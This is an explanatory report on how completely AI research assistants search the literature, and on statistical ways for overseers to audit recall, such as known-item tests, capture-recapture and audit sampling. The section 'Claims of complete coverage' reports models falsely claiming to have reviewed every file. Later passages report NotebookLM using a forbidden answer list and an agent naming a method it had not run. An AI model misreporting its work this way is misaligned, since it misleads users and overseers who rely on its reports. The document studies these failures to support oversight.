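*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven assistants against 72 highly cited survey articles about language models. The targets were the 3,815 papers that the surveys sort into categories, or about 53 per survey. In November and December 2025, the researchers gave each assistant the topic of each survey and asked for an organised list of papers. The best, OpenAI's Deep Research running on the model o3, found 20.92% of the target papers, or about 11 per survey. Gemini found 15%, Grok 13% and Perplexity 7%, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each found less than 5%. Over three runs, o3 found an average of 17.8%, so the 20.92% may be slightly high by chance.

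The instructions may partly explain some of the low scores. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao could not list papers without a version on the preprint server arXiv. Gemini's instructions wrongly described every survey's field as the alignment of language models. The other three assistants had neither problem.

The researchers later tested three newer models with web search. The table compares them with two of the original assistants.

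| Assistant | Papers listed per survey | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, late 2025 | 35 | 20.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen, late 2025 | 43 | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| Kimi-K3, retest | 66 | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, retest | 94 | 23.8% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, retest | 171 | 25.1% | 8.0% |

Qwen's recall rose almost sixfold, but the best recall of any assistant rose by only four points, and the assistant that reached it listed nearly five times as many papers as o3 had. The retest was somewhat harder because the newer models received a neutral description of the topic instead of the survey's title, they were told not to copy existing surveys, and failed runs counted as zero.

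The researchers changed the instructions because an assistant that finds the source survey could copy its references. In the original test, the assistants listed the source survey 119 times in 504 runs. Qwen accounted for 77 of these but had a recall of only 4%, so it evidently made little use of the reference lists.

A missed target paper may not be a real omission, because another expert would have chosen somewhat different papers for the survey. The scoring also understates precision, because it counts a good paper published after the survey as a mistake. Nobody asked human experts to do the same search, so there is no human score to compare with 21% or 25%. Some of the missing three quarters will be marginal, but probably not most, since specialists discussed and classified these papers in widely used surveys.

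### Questions with a definite answer

It is easier to prove that a search missed something when the question has a fixed set of correct answers. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) wrote 900 such questions in 17 fields for *DeepSearchQA*. Most are tied to a date or a named source so that the answers will not change. One asks for every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the original answer. The team then compared the results, corrected mistakes and removed ambiguous questions.

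A language model compared each assistant's answers with the reference set. An answer counted as fully correct only if it included every correct item and nothing else. The table shows three of the ten systems tested by January 2026.

| System | Exact set | Every correct item, plus wrong ones | Some correct items missing | No correct items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66% | 10% | 14% | 10% |
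| GPT-5 Pro | 65% | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44% | 12% | 24% | 20% |

Even the best system missed at least one correct answer on about a quarter of the questions. A user would have had trouble telling which answers were incomplete, since an incomplete list of countries looks much like a complete one.

These scores are much higher than those on *TaxoBench*, partly because the systems differ and partly because the task is easier. Many of the questions name a source that covers every candidate. For the question about countries, the assistant has to find the World Bank tables and filter them correctly, whereas no table lists every study that might report a side effect. The benchmark also includes questions with a single answer. A score of 66% is therefore a poor guide to recall in a literature search.

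Gupta and colleagues report that the share of fully correct answers rose from 67% with one attempt per question to 75% with two and 86% with eight, so a single run often misses an answer the same system can find. If a question counted as solved whenever any attempt was right, a user who didn't already know the answer would still have to work out which attempt to trust.

### Points that a report should cover

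Many users want a written report instead of a list, so some researchers measure how much of the expected content a report contains. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) derived that content from Wikipedia. They started with an article, followed its links up to three steps, and turned each link into a requirement, such as explaining how two people or organisations were connected. A language model then wrote a research question about the same material. The assistants saw only the question, and another model checked their reports against an average of 306 requirements.

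Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall coverage of the 16 assistants, at 57%, followed by Grok 4.5 at 51%. The older o3 Deep Research came third with 49%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 48%. Coverage on this test has therefore improved only slightly since the first research assistants.

The percentages differ from recall in the usual sense because the scoring gives a report partial credit for a subject when the report covers only the finer details. One of the two components of the scoring also gives extra weight to the subjects the report covers best. The scores are useful for comparing assistants because they agreed well with experts' ratings of 72 reports.

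The absolute coverage scores are much less certain than the ranking of the assistants. Claude Opus 4.8 had chosen the links and written the requirements, so Huang and colleagues had another model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild ten of the cases. Claude Opus 5's average coverage fell from 57% to 40%, and Grok's from 51% to 38%, but the four assistants they compared stayed in the same order. As with human assessors, changing who decides what matters can shift the scores by many points and barely affect the ranking.

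Many of the omissions would not matter to a reader. A good report on a broad subject can leave out a topic three links away from the main Wikipedia article, especially when the question deliberately avoids mentioning it. Using Wikipedia as the reference also favours assistants that search Wikipedia. Qwen3.8 Max covered 37% with its own web search but 48% when it followed the researchers' procedure and searched a saved copy of Wikipedia.

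Requirements written by people better reflect what a user would miss. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has 203 tasks developed from requests about everyday life and work, each with about 20 requirements written by experts. The best of 12 assistants, GPT-5.6 Sol, met 63.4% of the requirements, weighted by importance. The requirements cover accuracy, citations and presentation as well as completeness, so the 36.6% it did not meet includes mistakes other than omissions.

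### Never found, or found and left out

An assistant can score low because the missing items never appeared in its search results, or because they appeared but were dropped before the final list. The score alone does not show which happened. For *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the search records needed to tell the two apart. They surveyed 184 lead authors about 207 recent computer science papers, asking which earlier work had advanced each project or could have done so. Assistants received each project's initial research question and searched a fixed collection of about 191,000 earlier papers. The researchers then counted how many target papers each assistant ranked in its top 20.

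The table shows roughly where two of the assistants lost papers. The last two rows are calculated from the shares that the researchers report.

| What happened to the target papers | GPT-4.1 with a search tool | o3 with a deep research procedure |
|---|---|---|
| No search returned them | 54% | About 50% |
| A search returned them, but they missed the top 20 | About 6% | About 16% |
| They reached the top 20 | About 40% | About 34% |

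Most of the missed target papers never appeared in the search results. The o3 assistant also discarded about a third of the target papers it found. In one case, its first search for work on the limits of step-by-step reasoning in language models returned two target papers, in first and fifth place. It made 22 tool calls and left both papers out of its final ranking.

Searches after the first added little. The first search, which used the author's question unchanged, supplied about two thirds of the target papers that the assistants saw. Later queries sometimes drifted from the question. One question was how language-model agents could make better use of past experience, and three of the four target papers were in the search tool's top 30 for it. The GPT-4.1 assistant did not see them in its first results. Its next queries moved towards general work on transfer learning (applying skills learned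 on one task to another), and it found none of the four.

The assistants' main weakness was in choosing what to look for. The search tool matched meaning as well as words, but unfamiliar vocabulary remained a problem. Papers that the authors had rejected were at least as similar to their questions as the papers they had chosen. Letting an assistant read beyond the abstracts changed recall by at most four points, and having a model rewrite the questions did not reliably help.

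The assistants could also leave out papers they had been given. In a separate test, an assistant built on Gemini 3.7 Flash received the finished project's bibliography, which contained 95% of the target papers for the main research questions, but its top 20 included only 74%.

Overall, the best assistant built on Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model, placed 51% of the target papers in its top 20, compared with 42% for the GPT-4.1 assistant. But Fable's training data may have included the completed projects, so some of the improvement could come from memorization.

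These figures probably understate how well an assistant would do on an ordinary literature search, because a paper that inspired a project can be hard to recognise as relevant. The authors also chose the target papers in hindsight. When three authors of one paper labelled it separately, the coauthors picked only 43% to 60% of the papers that the first author had chosen. Missing a paper that an author valued is also less serious than missing a trial that bears directly on a drug's safety.

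### Stopping early and searching in circles

An assistant can also miss documents by stopping too soon. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* used GPT-5 to look for errors in the records of two assistants working on 403 tasks. On 174 tasks (43%), GPT-5 judged that the assistant built on GPT-5-mini had stopped before gathering enough evidence. It made the same judgment on only 18 tasks for the assistant built on MiroThinker-30B. But on 50 tasks, the MiroThinker assistant overlooked evidence it had already retrieved, compared with 6 for the GPT-5-mini assistant.

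Most of these tasks asked for a short answer, so an assistant that stopped early could still answer correctly. On one set of 100 tasks, GPT-5-mini completed only 19 without a process error but answered 41 correctly. Both models are also small, but the comparison shows that assistants with similar tools can fail in very different ways, so the same remedy won't work for all of them.

Searches are sometimes incomplete for mundane reasons. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, GPT-5 Pro found an Excel file that apparently contained all the airport data it needed, reported that it could not open the file and stopped. Gemini's assistant found the same data, continued with other sources and got part of the answer.

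But a long search can be incomplete too. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) tested seven assistants, including two built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, on collections in which people had already identified the relevant documents. The share of relevant documents found rose during the first few steps and then levelled off, while the assistants kept searching. Their later queries returned fewer new documents and more that they had already seen.

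Soudani and colleagues then added a program that tracked how many results were new and which parts of the question the assistant had covered. The program could instruct the assistant to continue, change direction or stop. In one collection, it cut searches by 14 and raised the accuracy of the final answers by 3%, on average. The assistants had been wasting effort on searches that returned repeated results, which a simple count of new documents could detect.

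In these experiments, many of an assistant's searches could have returned the same documents again, so a user who sees that it ran 40 searches may reasonably overestimate how thorough it was. When an assistant stops finding new documents, it may have run out of new queries to try while relevant documents remain, as can happen when people search.

### Estimates of completeness

An assistant could warn its user that a search is incomplete by estimating how much it has found. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SeekerGym* with 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine learning research. The assistant saw an article's opening summary and had to find the remaining passages through a search tool. The researchers had the complete article, so they knew which passages the assistant had missed.

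At best, a model found an average of 42.5% of the passages in Wikipedia articles and 29.2% of those in the surveys. The six models were small or already old when the paper appeared in April 2026, so stronger ones may find more. An article also reflects its editors' choices, and a reader could do without some of the passages.

In a further test, the models received an outline that put each passage they had found in its proper place and marked the gaps. With this help, the share found by Qwen3-235B rose from 41% to 58%. An assistant searching the web has no such outline, since drawing one up would require knowing what it had missed.

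The models also estimated what share of the passages they had found. Their estimates were biased, by amounts that differed from model to model, and the larger reasoning models needed the least correction. The researchers corrected the estimates using articles for which they knew the true share:

1. For each of these articles, they measured the gap between the model's estimate and the truth.
2. They found the margin that was large enough to cover 90% of the gaps.
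3. They subtracted the margin from each new estimate to get a cautious lower figure, and let the search stop only when that figure reached the target.

Suppose 90% of a model's estimates are within 25 percentage points of the truth. If it estimates that it has found 80% of the passages, a cautious estimate is 55%, so a user who needs 70% should let it keep searching. In the tests, ranges calculated this way contained the true share 90% of the time, as intended.

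The guarantee applies only to new questions that resemble the ones used for the correction. A margin calculated from Wikipedia articles could be far too small for a search of medical trials. To calculate a suitable margin, someone would need a set of medical questions with known answers, and would have to recalculate the margin whenever a change to the model affected its estimates.

A reader could easily confuse an assistant's confidence in its answer with the completeness of its search. *DualStake* (2026) notes that relatively few studies examine the confidence of deep research systems, and that most measure it only after the final answer. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested several public systems on questions on which people disagree. Bing's and You.com's systems expressed less confidence on these questions, but more than 90% of Perplexity's answers were very confident. In the systems' deep research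 modes, between 55% and 95% of answers presented only one side. A reader of a confident, one-sided answer cannot tell whether the assistant found no opposing evidence or found some and left it out.

### Claims of complete coverage

The clearest evidence on false claims of completeness comes from reviews of files, where completeness can be defined exactly. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five collections of files to review, such as a set of mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service. Each collection was small enough for the model to process at once. The researchers asked each model to report what its review had covered, then compared that report with a log of what the model had read.

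A file counted as covered if the model had seen even one line that appeared only in that file. By this generous standard, 67.9% of the 1,140 reviews were incomplete. The table shows four of the models and the overall result.

| Model | Reviews that covered every file | Incomplete reviews: claimed to be complete | Incomplete reviews: did not mention the gap | Incomplete reviews: admitted the gap |
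|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

More capable models were not always more honest about their coverage. Claude Fable 5 covered every file more often than any other model, but when it missed some, it claimed complete coverage about three quarters of the time. Grok seldom made a false claim, mainly because it usually did not mention that it had missed files.

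A model's claim to have covered every file is also weak evidence that it did. The models covered every file in 366 reviews and falsely claimed to have done so in 409. Even if they claimed completeness in all 366 complete reviews, fewer than half of all their claims of completeness would be true.

The researchers planted faults in the files, and models that falsely claimed a complete review missed the faults about 1.8 times as often as models that had reviewed everything. Requiring the models to divide the work among several copies of themselves improved coverage, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

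The models that reviewed files had a fixed set and could have read them all, so poor search results can't explain their failures. A web search, by contrast, has no equivalent record of everything relevant, which makes a false claim of completeness harder to catch. If models often misreport whether they opened every file in a folder, a statement that they searched the literature "comprehensively" is weak evidence that they did.

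A report can also mislead without claiming anything about its coverage. In 27.5% of the incomplete reviews that Smyth and colleagues examined, the model neither claimed to have read everything nor mentioned that it had not.

These experiments measure what models report about their own work. They do not measure what share of the relevant material readers think a report contains, so they cannot show whether readers overestimate recall as badly as the STAIRS lawyers did. The lawyers overestimated it without anyone telling them that the search was complete. People reading an assistant's report may also be misled by a false assurance that it was.

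## Spot-checking the searches of an AI research assistant

Since an assistant's own account of its coverage is unreliable, the person who relies on its report needs a separate check. The check can be fairly cheap if that person, the overseer, takes the steps in this order:

1. Write down what counts as relevant before seeing any results.
2. Fix the collection, if possible, so that a second search covers the same material as the first.
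3. Save a log of every query, every result and every item the assistant rejected.
4. Choose a check that suits the collection.
5. Have someone judge the items blind.
6. Report the estimate with its interval and the counts behind it.

### Before the search

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) shows why an overseer has to define which articles count before checking a search. The researchers asked five AI tools to find articles on the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. An earlier systematic search had found 102 articles that used the phrase, of which 18 discussed it in substance and 84 mentioned it in passing. The best score was 41% (42 of 102) when all the articles counted, and 67% (12 of 18) when only the substantial ones did. Either definition could be right, but an overseer who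 chooses between them after seeing the results can pick the one that makes the search look better.

In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim and colleagues kept the collection constant by giving assistants a saved set of papers and switching off web search. A company can do the same with its own files. On the open web, where results change from day to day, the overseer can at least save a dated copy of what each query returned.

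For *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) kept the kind of log an overseer needs. It records the exact queries, their dates, the raw results and the reason for each exclusion, so an outsider can trace how they narrowed 2,405 search results to 120 core papers.

An assistant's log should also record the pages it couldn't open. In the Spanish plume test, the American Meteorological Society's website blocked Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles. Codex, a similar tool that wasn't blocked, found 8. When a researcher logged both tools in to a university library, Codex's total rose from 42 to 82 and Claude Code's from 15 to 79. An overseer who read the log could find and fix a problem like this without sampling.

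The software should write the log, because the assistant's description of its work may be wrong. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that named a statistical method in its report but had run a simpler calculation. The overseer should count only the items the assistant lists. Gemini reported 35 articles on the Spanish plume but listed only 16, so nobody could check the other 19.

### When the overseer can list the collection

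In a closed collection, such as a company's incident files, the overseer can sample the documents the search left out and estimate recall, as a party to a lawsuit can.

The sample should include records that several searches have rejected. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), four screening workflows all rejected the same 209 of about 1,130 records. A language model later kept 13 of the 209. The researchers rechecked those 13 and found that 11 were clearly irrelevant, but that they should have read the other two in full.

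On the open web, the overseer can sample only the unused results that appear in the assistant's log. If the assistant saw 800 results and cited 60, a sample of the other 740 would show how much it wrongly dropped. But in the *ScholarCatalyst* tests, most of the missed papers had never appeared in the search results, so such a sample could contain few relevant papers even if recall was poor. To check for papers or pages the assistant never saw, the overseer has to use known items or a second search.

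### Known items

In a known-item test, the overseer collects some relevant items without telling the assistant what they are, then counts how many the assistant finds. If the assistant finds 24 of 30, its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%.

Many published tests use fewer items. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024) set a pass mark of 80% recall, and its search found 14 of 15 known studies, or 93%. The confidence interval starts at 68%, so the true recall could have been below 80%. A broader query found all 15 but returned about 69 times as many results, and the researchers kept the narrower one.

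Known items can come from earlier reviews or from colleagues who know the subject. Under the protocol in *Systematic Mapping Protocol. Generative AI-Augmented Requirements Engineering* (2026), researchers use both sources, but they also redesign their queries if the search misses these items. An overseer can't test a search with the same items that were used to improve it, but can use half of them for tuning and keep the other half hidden until the search is finished.

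Reference lists are a convenient source but include many off-topic papers. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), a language model rated only 51% of the papers that human authors had cited as at least moderately relevant. Lin and colleagues therefore applied their own definition of relevance to the reference lists of two earlier surveys, which left 83 papers. Their survey covered 79 of these, or 95%, with an interval of 88% to 98%. They call this relative recall because it measures coverage of those two lists, not of the whole literature.

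The items also have to stay hidden from the assistant. Al Kalbani and colleagues could not score a search by NotebookLM, Google's document assistant, because NotebookLM had used the public list of the 102 articles despite an instruction not to.

Even a well-run test tends to overstate recall, because the items people know about are usually easier to find. Together, the five tools in the Spanish plume test found 56% of all the articles but 78% of those published since 2020. An overseer who picked 30 recent articles as known items would probably have thought the search much better than it was.

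Unusual vocabulary has the same effect. In *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a database search found 145 (86%) of the 169 papers already in the author's collection. Many of the missed papers didn't use the field's standard terms, and an overseer is less likely to know about such papers.

A search can also get a perfect score on a check and still be incomplete. *Modular literature review* reports asking a panel of experts what its review had missed. Every study they suggested was already in the review, but 29 extra searches then found four records that it had probably missed.

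A low score is more convincing than a high one, because the bias makes recall look too high. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), seven deep research agents each searched five times for 19 known references on how a heart-muscle protein binds calcium. Even the best agent missed about half of them. An overseer who got that result could reject the search without a more precise test.

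A search method that does well on average can also do badly on a single question. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* tested a search filter on 1,456 clinical trials from 105 reviews. The filter found 98% of the trials, but 10 of the 34 it missed came from a single review. To judge one report, the overseer therefore needs known items on that report's question. Testing a few items on each of many questions can show how the assistant does in general, but the overseer should then calculate the interval with each question as one unit, because misses cluster within questions.

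### Two independent searches

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, needs no list of known items. A second searcher works on the same question without seeing the first search. An assessor then judges both sets of results blind and removes duplicates and irrelevant items.

Suppose the first search found 60 relevant items and the second found 40, with 24 in common. The first search found 24 of the second's 40 items, or 60%. If it was equally good at finding everything else, its 60 items are 60% of the total:

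total = first × second ÷ both = 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100

The two searches found 76 different items between them, so both missed about 24.

For small numbers, *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches* (Spoor, Airey and colleagues, 1996) recommends Chapman's formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives a total of 99, with a 95% interval of about 81 to 118, so the first search's recall is between 51% and 74%. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) shows that Chapman's formula often gives too low a total. Webster and Kemp's formula puts the number missed by both searches at 26 instead of 23.

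A much larger error can come from the assumption that every item is equally easy to find, which failed in the earlier example of documents that said "difficulty" instead of "accident". Searches that share an index or a model tend to miss the same items, which makes the estimated total too low and the estimated recall too high. If the two searchers deliberately look in different places, they will have few items in common, and the estimated total can be too high.

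Using models from two companies does not make the searches independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Neither study tested searching, but this much overlap in errors is a good reason to make the second search differ in other ways too. For example, a person could follow citations or use a specialist database that the assistant did not search.

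An easier check is to run the same assistant again. If the second run finds new relevant papers, the first was incomplete, but finding none is only weak evidence that the first was complete. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) reports that identical prompts produced markedly different reports, and that combining several runs roughly doubled the number of papers found.

A small overlap can also be misleading if nobody has checked the results for relevance. Irrelevant items rarely appear on both lists, so leaving them in makes the estimated total far too high. In *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), none of the four AI search engines returned even half of the web addresses they found between them. *Idea2Prior* (2026) found similarly low agreement between systems that search for papers, but cautioned that combining their lists would not necessarily give more relevant results.

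### How well capture-recapture has worked

Spoor and colleagues, working in nearly ideal conditions, looked for clinical trials published in *Diabetic Medicine* over almost eleven years, once through MEDLINE and once by going through the issues by hand. One search found 150 trials and the other 123, with 115 in common. From these counts, they estimated a total of 160, of which the two searches had found 158. The estimate is credible because the searches missed trials for different reasons. The person searching by hand overlooked some articles, and MEDLINE had indexed others badly.

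Most reviews compare databases, which are less independent. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* (Stelfox, Foster and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to a review of trauma care. Two databases yielded 174 articles and an estimated total of 186 (interval 180 to 194). A third database brought the number found to 186, matching that estimate, but the estimated total then rose to 236 (interval 211 to 284). Reviewers who stopped at two databases would have thought they had 94% of the articles, but the later estimate implies they had 74%. For the smaller set of articles that met the review's final criteria, the estimated total rose only from 42 to 43.

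Statisticians can allow for some dependence between sources when there are three or more, but their estimate of how many articles a search missed varies with the model they choose. *Boosting qualifies capture-recapture methods for estimating the comprehensiveness of literature searches* (2011) estimated that one review had missed 82 articles under one model and 127 under another. Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009), in *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule*, estimated that their search had found 1,246 of 1,838 potentially relevant articles, but called for more studies of the method as a stopping rule.

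None of these reviews had a known total to check its estimate against, but the Spanish plume test allows a rough check. Codex and ChatGPT Deep Research, which both ran on the model GPT-5.6 Sol, found 42 and 40 of the 102 articles. All five tools together found 57, so these two must have had at least 25 in common. Capture-recapture would therefore have estimated a total of at most 67 articles and put Codex's recall at 62% or more, when it was actually 41%.

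This is only one topic, and the two searches were closely related, so the error may be unusually large. Still, when an overseer has reason to think two searches share blind spots, it is safer to treat the estimated recall as an upper limit. The overseer can then use a low estimate to reject a search, but can't use a high one to certify it.

### Many reports

An organisation that receives hundreds of reports also needs to know how often they fail. It must first define failure, for example as a missed item that would change the report's main conclusion. A recall threshold is a poor substitute, because a search can find most of the relevant items and still miss some that would change the conclusion. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) recalculated the results of 2,512 medical reviews using only studies listed in PubMed.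 This kept 89% of the studies, but in about 10% of the reviews the main result changed by at least 20% or there was no data left to calculate it.

The organisation then decides how many failures it can tolerate. Marshall and colleagues cite a survey in which 556 guideline developers and policy makers would accept a median 10% risk of a wrong answer from a quick review. An organisation that uses reports for safety decisions may want a much lower limit.

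To test the limit, auditors check a random sample of reports. If they find no failures in 59 reports, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, because at a failure rate of 5%, a sample that size would contain no failures just under 5% of the time (0.95^59). For a limit of 1%, they need 299 reports with no failures. A check of 10 reports is much weaker. Even if 10% of all reports fail, a sample of 10 will contain no failures about 35% of the time.

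A good assistant can easily fail a test that requires a sample with no failures. The table shows how many reports auditors must check if they allow some failures, and how often an assistant with a true failure rate of 1% would pass the 5% test.

| Failures allowed in the sample | Reports to check for a 5% limit | Reports to check for a 1% limit | Chance that an assistant with a 1% failure rate passes the 5% test |
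|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 93% |

These sample sizes suit a long stream of reports. For a single batch of 500, samples of 56 and 225 with no failures would be enough for the two limits.

All these figures assume that an audit catches every failure, which no audit of an open-web search can do. If audits catch only half the failures, 59 clean reports support an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate, instead of 5%. The overseer can test the auditors by deleting an important source from some finished reports and checking whether they notice the gap. This test probably overstates the share of failures they catch, because sources the assistant found are likely to be easier to find than sources it missed.

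### Suspicious reports and cited sources

Auditors may prefer to check the reports that look weakest. Suppose they pick 50 of 500 reports because they are short or tentatively worded, and 10 of them fail. That 20% failure rate applies only to the 50, and the other 450 could contain no failures or a hundred. Finding no failures in the 50 would not reveal much about the rest either, since a long, confidently worded report can still have a serious omission. Checking suspicious reports is a good way to find errors to correct, but the auditors should keep those results separate from the random sample's.

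Checking the cited sources does not measure omissions either, because it covers only what the assistant found.

### Checking more where misses cost more

Auditors can check different kinds of report at different rates. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) points out that wrongly rejecting a study can lose evidence permanently, while wrongly keeping one only wastes time. It recommends that the people affected decide how much worse a wrong rejection is in each case.

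Suppose an audit costs $65, a failed report on drug safety costs $20,000 and a failed background briefing costs $500. If 5% of each kind fail and audits catch every failure, auditing a safety report prevents an average loss of $1,000 and auditing a briefing prevents an average loss of $25. It makes sense to audit every safety report, but only enough briefings to measure their failure rate.

The overseer should sort reports into groups before auditing them, then choose at random within each group. As with a stratified sample of documents, the overall failure rate has to weight each group by its size:

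overall failure rate = sum of (reports in group × failure rate in its sample) ÷ all reports

Every report needs some chance of selection. If auditors never check briefings, no weighting can show how often briefings fail.

### A model as first assessor

A language model can do much of the reading if a person checks the items it accepts and some of those it rejects. Suppose a sample contains 2,000 items. The model marks 120 of them relevant, and a person reads all 120 and finds that 50 are. The person also reads a random 300 of the 1,880 rejected items and finds three relevant ones. Each of these represents about six relevant items among the 1,880, so the model rejected an estimated 19 relevant items and the sample contains about 69 in all. The person has read 420 items instead of 2,000, but the interval is wider, from about 54 to 104, because the estimate of what the model missed is based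 on only three items.

This arrangement suits a model that accepts too much. When Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three AI tools all 102 articles, every tool identified the 18 substantial ones but also marked 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. A person who read everything a tool had marked would have found all 18. With other models or subjects, more substantial articles may be rejected, so the overseer can't skip the rejected articles when sampling.

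The person should not see the model's verdicts. When two people disagreed about a paper in a study by Lin and colleagues, a language model proposed a label. A third person, who saw the proposal, accepted it in 144 of 180 cases. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement was not independent. The model should also be unrelated to the assistant. In a study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own company.

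### Five hundred reports a month

Suppose a team receives 500 reports a month from an AI research assistant that searches the open web. Before each month's audits, the team puts 50 reports in a high-risk group because they inform safety decisions or include a claim that no evidence of something exists. The other 450 are routine.

For each audit, a different system searches a different index for the same question, and a language model screens the results. A person then judges the items the model accepted and a sample of those it rejected. These are mixed with some items from the original report, and the person can't see where each one came from. Suppose each audit takes an hour of the person's time at $60, plus $5 for the software. The team also tests its auditors each month with 20 finished reports, each with an important source deleted.

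| | High-risk reports | Routine reports | Reports with a deleted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number available | 50 | 450 | 20 |
| Number audited | All 50 | 93, chosen at random | All 20 |
| Cost | $3,250 | $6,045 | $1,300 |
| Result needed | No more than 5 failures | No more than 1 failure | At least 16 deletions caught |

The total is $10,595, compared with $32,500 for auditing all 500 reports. The team writes down its rules before the first audit:

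- A report fails if the audit finds a missed item that would change its main conclusion. A second person decides this.
- The team corrects every failed report before anyone uses it. If more than five high-risk reports fail, it stops using the assistant for high-risk questions until it has found the cause.
- If two or more routine reports fail, the team warns readers not to treat that month's reports as complete and looks for the cause in the logs. It does not draw another sample from the same batch in the hope of a pass.
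- If the auditors catch fewer than 16 of the 20 deletions, the month's audits cannot count as a pass.

In the first month, four high-risk reports and one routine report fail, and the auditors catch 18 of the 20 deletions. All three results are within the limits. Scaling up the one failure in 93 audited routine reports to all 450 gives about five, so the estimated total is nine failures in 500 reports, or 1.8%. Dividing the five observed failures by the 143 audits would have overstated the rate at 3.5%, because high-risk reports make up a tenth of the batch but more than a third of the audits.

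If the audits catch every failure, the failure rate for routine reports is at most about 5%, or 22 reports, at 95% confidence. The auditors caught 18 of the 20 deletions, or 90%, which raises the limit to about 5.6%. With so few deletions, the true catch rate could be as low as 68%, which would raise the limit to 7.3%. The team should report both higher figures alongside the 5%.

The 357 unaudited routine reports probably still contain about four failures. If a reader later wants to use one of these reports to show that no study of a side effect exists, the team should move it to the high-risk group and audit it first.

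If each of the next two months also has one failure in 93 routine reports, the team will have found three in 279. Before any correction for missed failures, that supports an upper limit of about 2.8% on the failure rate, provided the assistant and the kinds of question have not changed. If the developer replaces the model, the team has to start counting again.
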